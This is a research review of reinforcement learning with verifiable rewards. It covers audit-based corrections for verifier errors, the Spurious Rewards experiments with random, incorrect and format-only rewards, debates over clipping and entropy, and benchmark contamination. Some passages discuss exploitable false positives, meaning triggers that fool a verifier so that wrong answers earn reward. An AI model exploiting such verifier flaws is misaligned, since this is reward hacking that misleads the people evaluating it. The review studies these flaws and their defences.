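Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate, the direction in which ordinary training moves the parameters. Let h be the gradient of the probability of false positives, estimated from the audits. Moving against h would make false positives rarer, but it could also make correct responses rarer, since the two share parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore first remove the part of h that lies along g:

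update = g − λ × [h − (h · g / g · g) × g]

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. The expression in brackets is perpendicular to g, so for a small step it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate rises. Every accepted response is either correct or a false positive, so any probability the correction removes from false positives goes to correct responses.

In the earlier case of three responses with separate scores, the policy gives the correct response 40% of the time, the false positive 20% and the rejected response 40%. Under ordinary training, the probability of the correct response rises at a rate of 0.070 and that of the false positive at 0.019. With λ = 1, the rates are 0.105 and −0.015. The combined probability of the two responses rises at about 0.090 in both cases. If λ is below 0.56, the correction is too weak to stop the false positive from becoming more common.

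Moya and colleagues also bound, over a whole run, the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the audits cover every false positive and the correction stays strong enough relative to this share, the share shrinks exponentially towards a limit, which is lower for a larger λ. Auditing a random sample of accepted responses can also work. If each one has a one-in-four chance of being audited, each false positive found counts four times in the estimate of h. The estimate is then right on average, but noisier.

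The correction was first tested on contextual bandits, simple problems in which a policy picks one response to each question and immediately gets a reward. With a small neural network as the policy, the correction made false positives rarer and correct responses more common. Without the perpendicular step, it initially made both rarer. Gradient regularisation, a remedy that uses no information about correctness, let false positives increase.

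The language-model test used the digit-replacement task described earlier. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, only 2.2% of Qwen2-0.5B's responses were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised this to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. These are averages over five repeats.

The result with full audits is less impressive than it looks, because a developer who can audit every accepted response already has a perfect verifier and could use it as the reward. The result with a quarter of accepted responses audited is more useful, but a developer could more simply set the reward to 0 whenever an audit finds a false positive. False positives would then earn 0.75 on average, and correct responses would earn 1. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, a trigger that worked 80% of the time slowed learning but didn't fully destroy it, so even this simpler method might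 prevent a collapse.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward correction (El Mansouri and colleagues) | Random flips; real reward models | Up to 6.7 points with reward models | Labels for a fifth of the training questions |
| Forward correction (Cai and colleagues) | Random and format-dependent errors; real verifiers | 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers | A second check of about 10% of rejections |
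| TinyV (Xu and colleagues) | False negatives of a rule-based checker | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step |
| xVerify | Errors of Math-Verify | 0.8 points | Running a judging model |
| Fine-tuned judge (*AdvJudge-Zero*) | Exploitable false positives | No collapses, against eight before | Finding the inputs that fool the judge |
| Audit correction (Moya and colleagues) | A planted, exploitable false positive | 95.2% correct, against 2.2% | Reliable labels for a quarter of accepted responses |

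The results can't be used to rank the remedies, because the remedies were tested against different errors. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy that anyone had shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. They found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, and each study covered one task or a few models.

Audits would be by far the most expensive remedy at full scale. Training DeepSeek's R1-Zero required more than five million verdicts. If its verifier had accepted half of the responses, auditing a quarter of those would have meant checking over 600,000 responses. A stronger language model could do the auditing, but it would make mistakes too, and Moya and colleagues warn that inaccurate audit labels weaken the correction.

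## Experiments that train on random, incorrect or format-only rewards

Correcting a real verifier's errors often raises accuracy by only a few points, possibly because some of the gain from RLVR never depended on correct verdicts. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the verifier with *spurious rewards*, which have little, no or negative correlation with correctness. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from ordinary ones.

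### Five ways to assign the reward

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on mathematics, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained it for 300 steps on problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. In each step, the model generated 16 responses to each of 64 problems, and the algorithm made eight updates from these 1,024 responses. The table shows how each reward worked and how much it raised accuracy from the untrained model's 49.4%.

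| Reward | Responses that earn it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Those that match the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Those that match this most common answer, using only problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each response, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
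| Format | Those that put anything in an answer box | 13.8 |

A model's most common answer is often right, so the majority vote is not a spurious reward. The other three rewards below the ground truth either ignore correctness or favor incorrect answers.

Most of the gains appeared within 50 steps, though they took longer with random rewards. The ranking of the rewards also changed during training. The model trained on format rewards scored 71.4% at step 150 but 63.2% at the end, while the one trained on random rewards rose from 65.0% to 70.8%. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence that one reward works better than another.

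Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, without which the average update would be zero. Even if most rewarded responses happened to be correct, that would not explain the gain, because GRPO subtracts the group average and most penalised responses would be correct too.

Training with reward probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0.1% eventually produced similar gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one of the 64 groups in a step contains a reward, so almost none of the groups affect the update. With a probability of zero, the model didn't change.

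### Smaller gains on newer questions

On AIME 2024, the ground-truth reward raised accuracy by 15.3 points, the format reward by 10.3, and the incorrect and random rewards by 10.2 each. AIME 2025 came out after the training data cutoffs of all the models in the study. On that test, the ground-truth reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Each AIME test has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about 2 points may not be meaningful. They suggest that the newer questions are less like what Qwen learned in pretraining, so spurious rewards have less existing knowledge to bring out. Memorised test questions are another possible explanation.

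### Results for other models

Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B started at 41.6% on MATH-500 and gained at least 13.2 points from every reward, including the random one. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B clearly improved with every non-random reward. Smaller models were generally less likely to benefit from random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest this is because larger models retain more knowledge from pretraining that such rewards can bring out.

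OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0% on MATH-500. It gained 15.5 points with the ground-truth reward and no more than 0.4 with any other. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained about 7 points with either the ground-truth or the majority-vote reward, but lost accuracy with the spurious rewards. Qwen models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning barely improved with any reward, including the ground truth, probably because their earlier training had produced most of the available gain.

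These differences cast doubt on other training methods that researchers had tested mainly on Qwen. Shao and colleagues retested two of them on ten models. Test-time reinforcement learning (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on unlabelled test questions and rewards agreement with its current majority answer. One-shot reinforcement learning (Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains on a single problem with a correct label. Both consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, gave little or no gain on other models.

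The one-shot retest may underestimate one-shot training. Shao and colleagues left out a term that encourages varied responses, and they used the same training problem for every model, although Wang and colleagues had suggested that different models may need different problems. Shao and colleagues' one-shot version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% on MATH-500, while the model Wang and colleagues had released scored 71.2%. If the set-up can lower a Qwen model's score by 16 points, it could also hide a gain in a Llama or OLMo model.

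Later work shows that random rewards can help some models outside the Qwen family. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. One checkpoint started at 13.5%. In 16 runs with random rewards on a fixed set of its own responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and reached 57.0% in the best run. A slightly earlier checkpoint, trained on the same responses and rewards, gained only 2.9 points. Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Qwen's developers. The effect seems to depend on what a model has learned before RLVR starts, and a single run can easily fail to show it.

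### Writing code that never runs

Shao and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-Math's responses to find out why the model was so easy to improve. When they asked it for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short Python program, followed by the output 10.816653826391969, and then gave the correct answer, 3√13. The model could not run Python, so it had predicted the output token by token, correctly to more than a dozen decimal places.

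They call this *code reasoning*. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python. Of these, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the responses without code. In the table, only the two mathematics models were more accurate when they used code.

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
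| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

Four other models, including OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, never wrote code. The 40.0% figure for OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2-7B trained to follow instructions, comes from only ten responses.

Higher accuracy with code doesn't prove that the code helps, because the model may write code mostly for questions that are easier for it. The wording of a question also affects whether the model writes code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a program to convert 999 to base six and got 4323 instead of 4343. When Shao and colleagues described the same task as counting 999 objects with only the digits 0 to 5, the model used no code and answered correctly. They suspect that its pretraining data contained many solutions with code, and that it writes code when a question resembles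 those examples.

With most rewards, the share of responses containing code rose to about 90% within the first 15 steps. With random rewards it rose more gradually, to as much as 95.6%. With the ground-truth reward it also rose at first, but then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

To see how much of the gain came from this change, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test questions by whether the model used code before training and at step 150. On average across the five rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from questions on which the model had switched from words to code. The last column of the table gives this share for each reward, calculated from Shao and colleagues' counts.

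| Reward | Accuracy at step 150 | Responses with code at step 150 | Share of gain from questions that switched to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 47% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 72% | 50% |
| Incorrect label | 73.6% | 86% | 59% |
| Format | 71.4% | 93% | 75% |
| Random | 65.0% | 82% | 82% |

The average combines very different results from different rewards. With random rewards, nearly all of the gain came from questions that switched to code. On questions where the model used code before and after training, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%, so training hadn't made the model better at code reasoning. With the ground-truth reward, the largest part of the gain, 43%, came from questions that the model answered in words before and after training.

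The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, used code less often after training. It was more accurate when it reasoned in words than in code, and 93.9% of its average gain came from questions on which it stopped using code.

### Forcing, rewarding and forbidding code

If switching to code causes the gain, other ways of making the model write code should help too. Shao and colleagues made each model start its response with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% and that of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.2% to 60.4%. Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 3.0% to 13.0%, which is harder to explain because it had never written code on its own.

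They then rewarded every response that contained the word "python", whatever its answer. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its responses, and the two mathematics models improved at least as much as they did with the prompt. Other models improved little.

Rewarding the word "python" ruined accuracy in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, but not in Qwen2.5-Math. The difference fits their idea of conditional advantage. Qwen2.5-Math's responses with "python" were correct more often than its other responses, so rewarding the word also rewarded a useful method.

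The strongest test was to forbid code. Shao and colleagues combined three of the rewards with a second condition, so that a response earned nothing if it contained "python". The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed by reward:

- The format reward no longer improved the model, as the code explanation predicts.
- The incorrect-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. Its gains on AMC and AIME shrank but didn't disappear.
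- The ground-truth reward still improved the model.

The second result limits how much the switch to code can explain. At step 150, 59% of the gain from incorrect labels had come from questions on which the model switched to code, yet forbidding code did not hurt performance on MATH-500. The model must have had another way to improve, so the 59% doesn't measure how much of the gain code caused. Shao and colleagues don't report the same test for random rewards, where the code explanation otherwise looks strongest.

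Withholding reward from responses that contain code also helped OLMo2-7B-SFT, which had been writing a lot of bad code. Its accuracy fell with the plain format and incorrect-label rewards, but rose by 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively with this condition added. The condition gives this model useful information because it discourages a method that usually fails.

Training can also change how often a model repeats itself. Qwen2.5-Math models often do so, though less when they write code. A reward for any response that didn't repeat a string more than ten times improved both Qwen2.5-Math models and did little or nothing for the others. Shao and colleagues therefore present code reasoning as one example of a useful habit, not as a full explanation of the gains.

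### Why incorrect labels still carry information

A reward for incorrect answers gives the policy more guidance than a random reward does. Suppose the label for the train question is the policy's usual answer, "4 hours", which is wrong. Of eight rollouts, three end with "4 hours", two with the correct "3 hours" and one with "5 hours", while two repeat themselves until the software cuts them off. The three that match the label get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. The update favours a wrong answer over the right one, but it also favours finished solutions over unfinished ones.

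*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) distinguishes this reward from an *inverted* one, which gives 1 to every response that isn't correct. In the same group, an inverted reward would produce an advantage of +0.58 for all six failures, including the two unfinished responses, and −1.73 for both correct responses. Its J is −1, the lowest possible value, while J with the incorrect label is −0.5 because only half of the failures match the label.

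Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why incorrect labels help. Many of these labels are close to the right answer, so a response that matches one may contain mostly correct reasoning. A response must also give an answer that the verifier can find, so rewarding a match partly rewards correct formatting. Neither effect depends on code, so both could contribute to the gain that remained when code was forbidden.

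Zhu and Kang found that some of the labels were correct, so the gain of 24.1 points does not measure the effect of incorrect labels alone.

### How much the prompt matters

All the gains are measured from the untrained model's score of 49.4%, which depends heavily on the prompt. Shao and colleagues used the default prompt for Qwen2.5-Math, which asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. They also tested the untrained model with four other prompts. Two came from earlier research projects, SimpleRL-Zoo and Sober Reasoning. One only added "Math Problem:" before the question, and one was meaningless Latin placeholder text.

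| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Sober Reasoning | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The placeholder text raised accuracy by 19.4 points, more than any of the sensible prompts. Spurious Rewards also found that other irrelevant prompts don't always help, so the 19.4-point gain shows how sensitive the model can be to its prompt, not the effect of a typical meaningless prompt.

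Better formatting explains only a small part of this increase. With the default prompt, about 63% of the readable answers were correct. At that rate, accuracy would have been about 53% if the placeholder text had only raised the share of readable answers to 84.1%.

The apparent gain from spurious rewards depends on the prompt given to the untrained model. The model trained with random rewards scored 70.8%, only 2.0 points more than the untrained model with placeholder text. The model trained with format rewards scored 63.2%, the same as the untrained model with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt. But the model trained with ground-truth rewards scored 78.5%, almost 10 points more than the untrained model with its best prompt.

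Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They compared the starting scores reported in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores from standardised tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 64% on the standardised MATH-500 test, rather than the reported 49%. They argued that if better prompts and settings can produce the same improvement, reinforcement learning may only be teaching the model to cope with the test format.

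A reader replied that a better test set-up might raise the trained models' scores by as much, which would leave the gains intact. Chandak and colleagues had been unable to check this because they knew of no released versions of the trained models. Shao and colleagues' prompt experiments suggest that the gains would shrink. The trained models ended with similar scores whether they were trained and tested with the default, "Math Problem:" or SimpleRL-Zoo prompt. The better prompts raised the starting score much more than the final one.

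### Random rewards with other algorithms

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) questioned whether random rewards reliably improve even Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it on the MATH dataset with four algorithms. Two of them, RLoo and REBEL, are designed to follow the true gradient of the expected reward. With random rewards this gradient is zero on average, because no change to the policy can raise the expected reward. As expected, accuracy stayed flat with random rewards and rose only with ground-truth ones.

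GRPO and PPO changed the model's accuracy considerably, but did not always improve it. Accuracy rose in one GRPO run and fell in another with a different random seed. This conflicts with Shao and colleagues' report of consistent gains over several seeds.

Oertell and colleagues also tested GRPO without a language model, on a problem in which a policy repeatedly chooses between two options with the same average reward. GRPO shifted the policy towards whichever option it had preferred at the start, while REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, did not. They blame GRPO's shortcuts, such as clipping and normalisation, for moving a policy when the rewards contain no information. Chen and colleagues write that Oertell and colleagues also blame evaluation artefacts, but Oertell and colleagues mention only the algorithm in their own summary.

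The two-option result supports Shao and colleagues' view that training can strengthen a model's existing preferences without useful rewards. The disagreement is about how reliably this helps. Strengthening those preferences raises accuracy only if they favour correct answers, and even then a noisy run may leave the model with different preferences.

### What Shao and colleagues conclude

In the June 2025 preprint, Shao and colleagues proposed that RLVR brings out reasoning that a model learned in pretraining, but they left the exact mechanism for later work. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they give clipping as the explanation and state more firmly that large gains on Qwen models can occur without any real improvement in capability. The ICML 2026 version keeps both changes.

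*Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test new training methods on several model families and include a spurious reward as a control. If a new method raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 20 points, for example, a comparison with random rewards would show whether the method adds anything.

Shao and colleagues say that factors other than clipping may contribute to the gains from random rewards, and they haven't identified all the behaviors that training can strengthen. They also can't explain why a prompt to use Python helps Qwen2.5-1.5B but harms Qwen2.5-7B, although both models had the same pretraining data.

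Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the results strongly support the view that this kind of training mostly elicits existing behaviour. But he expects much larger reinforcement learning runs to teach new behaviour as well. Shao and colleagues' experiments can't settle whether they would, because each run took only about a day on eight GPUs.

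## Can the training algorithm itself explain gains from random rewards?

A random reward is independent of the response, and GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so every response has an expected advantage of zero, whether or not it is correct or contains Python code. The updates should therefore provide no learning signal on average, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, while Chen and colleagues argue that clipping isn't the cause. Chance may also explain part of the gain in any single run.

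### How clipping leaves an average push

Clipping depends on a ratio, R, which is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. R starts at 1. It changes because the algorithm makes several updates from each batch of responses (eight in Shao and colleagues' runs), and the earlier updates have already moved the policy by the time of the later ones. With a clipping limit of ε, a token with advantage A contributes this gradient:

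- if A is positive: A × ∇R while R is below 1 + ε, and 0 above that
- if A is negative: A × ∇R while R is above 1 − ε, and 0 below that

The gradient ∇R is the direction of parameter change that raises the token's probability fastest. A reward therefore has no effect on a token whose probability has already risen too far, nor does a penalty on one whose probability has already fallen too far.

To average this over random rewards, let μ be the chance of a positive advantage multiplied by the average size of the positive advantages. The overall average is zero, so negative advantages contribute exactly −μ. The expected gradient is then:

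- +μ × ∇R if R is below 1 − ε
- 0 if R is between the limits, because rewards and penalties cancel
- −μ × ∇R if R is above 1 + ε

Outside the limits only rewards or only penalties still count, and they push the token back towards its old probability.

This push favours likely tokens because the clipping limits are proportional to the old probability. Shao and colleagues give an example with ε = 0.2. A token with an old probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is above 1, so clipping never pushes it down. Clipping does push it up if its probability falls below 0.68. If a token's old probability is 0.02, clipping pushes it down once its probability exceeds 0.024. Shao and colleagues conclude that training concentrates probability on whatever was already likely under the policy.

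The rare token also gets an upward push if its probability falls below 0.016, so the example alone doesn't prove the conclusion. But in log odds, the upper limit of 0.024 is slightly closer (0.19 away) than the lower limit of 0.016 (0.23 away), so random movement crosses the upper limit more often. The common token has to move 0.98 in log odds to reach its lower limit of 0.68, which will seldom happen within eight small updates. If clipping does concentrate the policy, it probably does so mainly by keeping the probabilities of rare tokens low.

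This explanation also fits the differences between models. Clipping would strengthen a helpful tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was more accurate when it wrote code, and a harmful one in OLMo2-7B-SFT.

### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the training objective, enlarged the batch for each update to include the whole set of new responses, or collected fewer responses at a time. The last two changes leave only one update per set of responses, so R is always 1 and no token reaches a limit.

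With clipping, accuracy rose, as did the average probability of the tokens in the model's responses and the share of responses containing code. Without clipping, the average token probability stayed roughly constant, and accuracy showed no robust gain over 650 steps.

The runs with changed batch sizes are weak evidence because they made only an eighth as many updates per step, so their 650 steps contained as many updates as about 81 ordinary steps. Random rewards were slow to produce gains even with clipping, so a flat curve may just mean that the policy had hardly changed.

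Removing clipping from the objective avoids this problem, but the results then varied widely with the random seed, and some runs reached high accuracy. When Shao and colleagues averaged over seeds, they found a consistent gain with clipping and no meaningful gain without it. Their results show that a model can improve without clipping, and suggest that clipping makes improvement more likely.

### The case against clipping

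Chen and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset, with the same learning rate, group size and clipping limit, and got nearly the opposite result. Their unclipped runs often improved, while some of their clipped runs got worse. They also tried tighter limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% whatever the limit. If clipping caused the gain, a tighter limit should change it.

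The reason for the conflict is unclear. Chen and colleagues point to the prompt, and write that Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. But Shao and colleagues list that instruction in their default prompt.

Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping is too weak to matter. In their runs, it affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They split the training objective into a raw term, which is the objective without clipping, and a correction for the upper clipping limit. They prove that, with their settings, the expected absolute size of the raw term is at least 17 times that of the correction.

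This comparison ignores direction. The raw term is large in each update, but with random rewards its direction varies and it averages out to zero. A small correction that always points the same way can add up to more over many updates. Suppose the raw term has a size of 17 and a random sign, while the correction has a size of 1 and a constant sign. After N updates, the raw terms add up to about 17 × √N and the corrections to N. The two totals are equal after 289 updates, or about 36 training steps. After 300 steps, the corrections add up to almost three times as much.

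The example shows only that a ratio of 17 can't rule out clipping as the cause of the gains. Real corrections don't all point the same way, and the true ratio may be well above 17, so clipping may still have too little effect to explain them. The unclipped runs that improved are much better evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation than the bound is.

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping mainly keeps training stable. In their experiment without clipping, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply.

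### Does a more decided policy score higher?

Chen and colleagues do find that clipping changes the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. For options with probabilities p, entropy is the sum of −p × log p. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69, while a 95% to 5% split has 0.20. In their random-reward runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it.

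Random rewards favour no option, but without clipping they can still raise the entropy of a nearly certain policy, because equal and opposite changes in log odds change its probabilities by unequal amounts. If a policy chooses an option 95% of the time, raising the log odds by 0.5 takes it to 96.9%, while lowering them by 0.5 takes it to 92.0%. The average entropy of these two outcomes is higher than the entropy at 95%.

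Chen and colleagues calculate that, when a policy chooses between two options, unclipped updates from random rewards raise its entropy if the more likely option has a probability above 82.4% and lower it otherwise. They sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training questions, and the policy was skewed enough for entropy to rise on 358 of the questions.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed the two clipping limits separately in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. The upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it when a few tokens already hold most of the probability, as they usually do in pretrained language models. They regard falling entropy as the consistent cause of gains from random rewards across many model families.

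Chen and colleagues' experiments contradict this as a general explanation. Some of their unclipped runs improved while entropy rose. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are harder than its usual training data. With clipping, entropy fell, but accuracy fluctuated without much improvement over 20 passes through the data. The stronger QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama model improved early in training on the same problems.

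Lower entropy makes a policy give its most likely answer more often. If it answers a question correctly 60% of the time, this can raise its accuracy on that question to 100%. But if it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, its accuracy can fall to zero. Shao and colleagues make a similar point about habits such as writing code. The two teams agree that clipping concentrates the policy and that this helps only some models, but they disagree about whether clipping produced the gains on MATH-500.

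### The reward-misalignment model

Chen and colleagues noticed that initially more accurate models gain more from random rewards and have steadier training curves. They attribute both patterns to how much advantage random rewards divert from correct responses.

Suppose n of the G responses in a group are correct. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, and add up the results for the correct responses. With a perfect verifier this total is n × (1 − n/G). Chen and colleagues define the *damage* as this ideal total minus the total that random rewards actually give. With rewards assigned by coin flip:

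expected damage = n(G − n)/G

variance of the damage = n(G − n)/(4G)

The formula for expected damage is symmetric, as the table for groups of 16 shows, so the damage shrinks as n grows only when more than half of the responses are correct. Their conclusion that random rewards harm strong models less holds only in that case.

| Correct responses | Total with a perfect verifier | Expected damage | Expected total with random rewards | Standard deviation |
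|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.48 |

A group with 4 correct responses has the same expected damage as one with 12. The damage always equals the total that a perfect verifier would have given, so the expected total with random rewards is zero in every row, and on average the policy gets no push towards correct answers. Damage is low at 15 correct responses because there was little left to learn from that group.

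Chen and colleagues refine the argument by dividing the damage into two parts. When more than half of the responses are correct, less of the damage comes from groups in which false positives outnumber false negatives, and this share keeps falling as accuracy rises. But this division doesn't change the total damage, so the expected push is still zero.

The variance is more useful because it could explain why models that start near 70% accuracy train more smoothly than those that start near 50%. The standard deviation is largest when half the responses are correct and falls as accuracy approaches 100%. By the same formula, very weak models should train equally smoothly.

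Mao and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the model. They trained two OLMo-2-7B checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards, so the damage was identical, yet the later checkpoint gained much more. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, and the later one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, which used more carefully selected data. The later checkpoint was still weak at the test problems before this training, so a model doesn't have to be strong at a task to benefit.

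### How much could be chance?

Updates that average to zero still move the policy in any one run, just as a series of coin flips rarely gives exactly equal numbers of heads and tails. A habit such as writing code affects many questions, so a drift in that one habit can change a test score by many points.

Suppose a model starts by writing code in 65% of its responses, and random drift eventually makes it write code either always or never. If the average over many runs stays at 65%, 65% of runs must end with code in every response. A model that performs better when it writes code would therefore improve in most runs, even though the algorithm favours neither outcome. In an experiment with three runs, all three would improve 27% of the time. This simplified example shows how a few successful runs can look like a consistent effect.

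Experiments that change models at random make the idea more plausible. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of pretrained models. A substantial fraction of the altered copies of large, well-pretrained models did better on particular tasks, but hardly any copies of small models did. Combining the best copies by majority vote was competitive with GRPO.

However, selection inflates such results. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers made 300 randomly altered copies of a model, kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of questions, and tested them on another. On school mathematics, on average only a fifth of the 20 still beat the original. Voting also raises scores. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), researchers kept the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct frozen, added fixed random numbers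 to its output scores, selected the best versions, and combined their answers by vote. This raised its MATH-500 score from 63.3% to 81.3%. Changing the weights at random instead, with the same selection and voting, gave 74.7%.

Researchers can also introduce selection into a training study by reporting the best checkpoint or the best run. Shao and colleagues avoided selecting a checkpoint by reporting the score at the final step, smoothed over ten steps. The choice of run can matter a great deal, since the best of Mao and colleagues' 16 runs gained about three times the average.

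*What Broke & Why* (2026) measured how much results vary between seeds. With that much variation, a reliable comparison needs 16 runs of each kind to establish a difference of 5 points and about a hundred to establish 2 points. Fluctuation between checkpoints of a single run can't replace this measurement, because it doesn't show how much separate runs differ.

At that level of variation, a gain of 21 points would stand out even in a single run, so ordinary noise is a poor explanation for Shao and colleagues' main result. But random rewards probably make runs vary more. In Oertell and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports similarly inconsistent results on newly made arithmetic problems. If the spread between runs were twice as large, detecting a 10-point difference between clipped and unclipped training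 would take 16 runs of each kind. Chen and colleagues did six runs at each of their tighter clipping limits.

Oertell and colleagues' results aren't directly comparable with the others. Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell's team used a fifth of Shao and colleagues' learning rate and half their batch size, and cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. But in Oertell and colleagues' two-option problem, GRPO moved the model towards the option it was already more likely to choose. This is evidence that the algorithm can push a model in a consistent direction as well as cause random drift, though it doesn't separate the effect of clipping from that of GRPO's other features.

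### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Park and colleagues' analysis suggests a better test than turning clipping on or off. Researchers could train the same model with random rewards in four settings: both clipping limits, only the upper limit, only the lower limit, and neither. The explanations predict different average results for these settings. Each setting would need the same number of updates, at least 16 seeds and a final step fixed in advance.

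| Explanation | Both limits | Upper limit only | Lower limit only | Neither limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens good habits | Gain | Largest gain | No gain, or a loss | No gain |
| Falling entropy raises accuracy | Gain if entropy falls | Gain | Loss | Loss if entropy rises |
| Random drift | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others |

Drift could produce an average gain if random changes to a model help more often than they harm, but the gain shouldn't depend on the clipping limits. Repeating the experiment with a model whose most common habit is a bad one, such as OLMo2-7B-SFT, would distinguish the first two explanations. If clipping strengthens habits, accuracy should fall when only the upper limit is applied, even though entropy also falls. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about a day on eight GPUs, so testing all four settings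 would take 64 days per model on one eight-GPU machine.

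## Do the gains come from memorised test questions or from earlier learning?

Clipping, falling entropy and random drift could each change a model's behaviour without useful rewards, but none of them supplies correct answers. If accuracy rises with random rewards, the model must already have been close to giving those answers. It may have memorised the test questions during pretraining, which is called contamination, or it may have learned general skills that it didn't use reliably. There is strong evidence that Qwen models have memorised many MATH-500 questions. But random rewards have also raised some models' scores on newly generated problems, which no model can have memorised.

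### Completing questions from memory

*Reasoning or Memorization?* gave models the first part of benchmark questions and let them continue. One question began "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of it word for word and then solved it correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question. The table shows the share of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60%.

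| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B couldn't have produced the exact wording of more than half the questions in a benchmark by chance, so its pretraining data almost certainly contained them, or close copies. The zeros on the newer benchmarks, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, fit this explanation.

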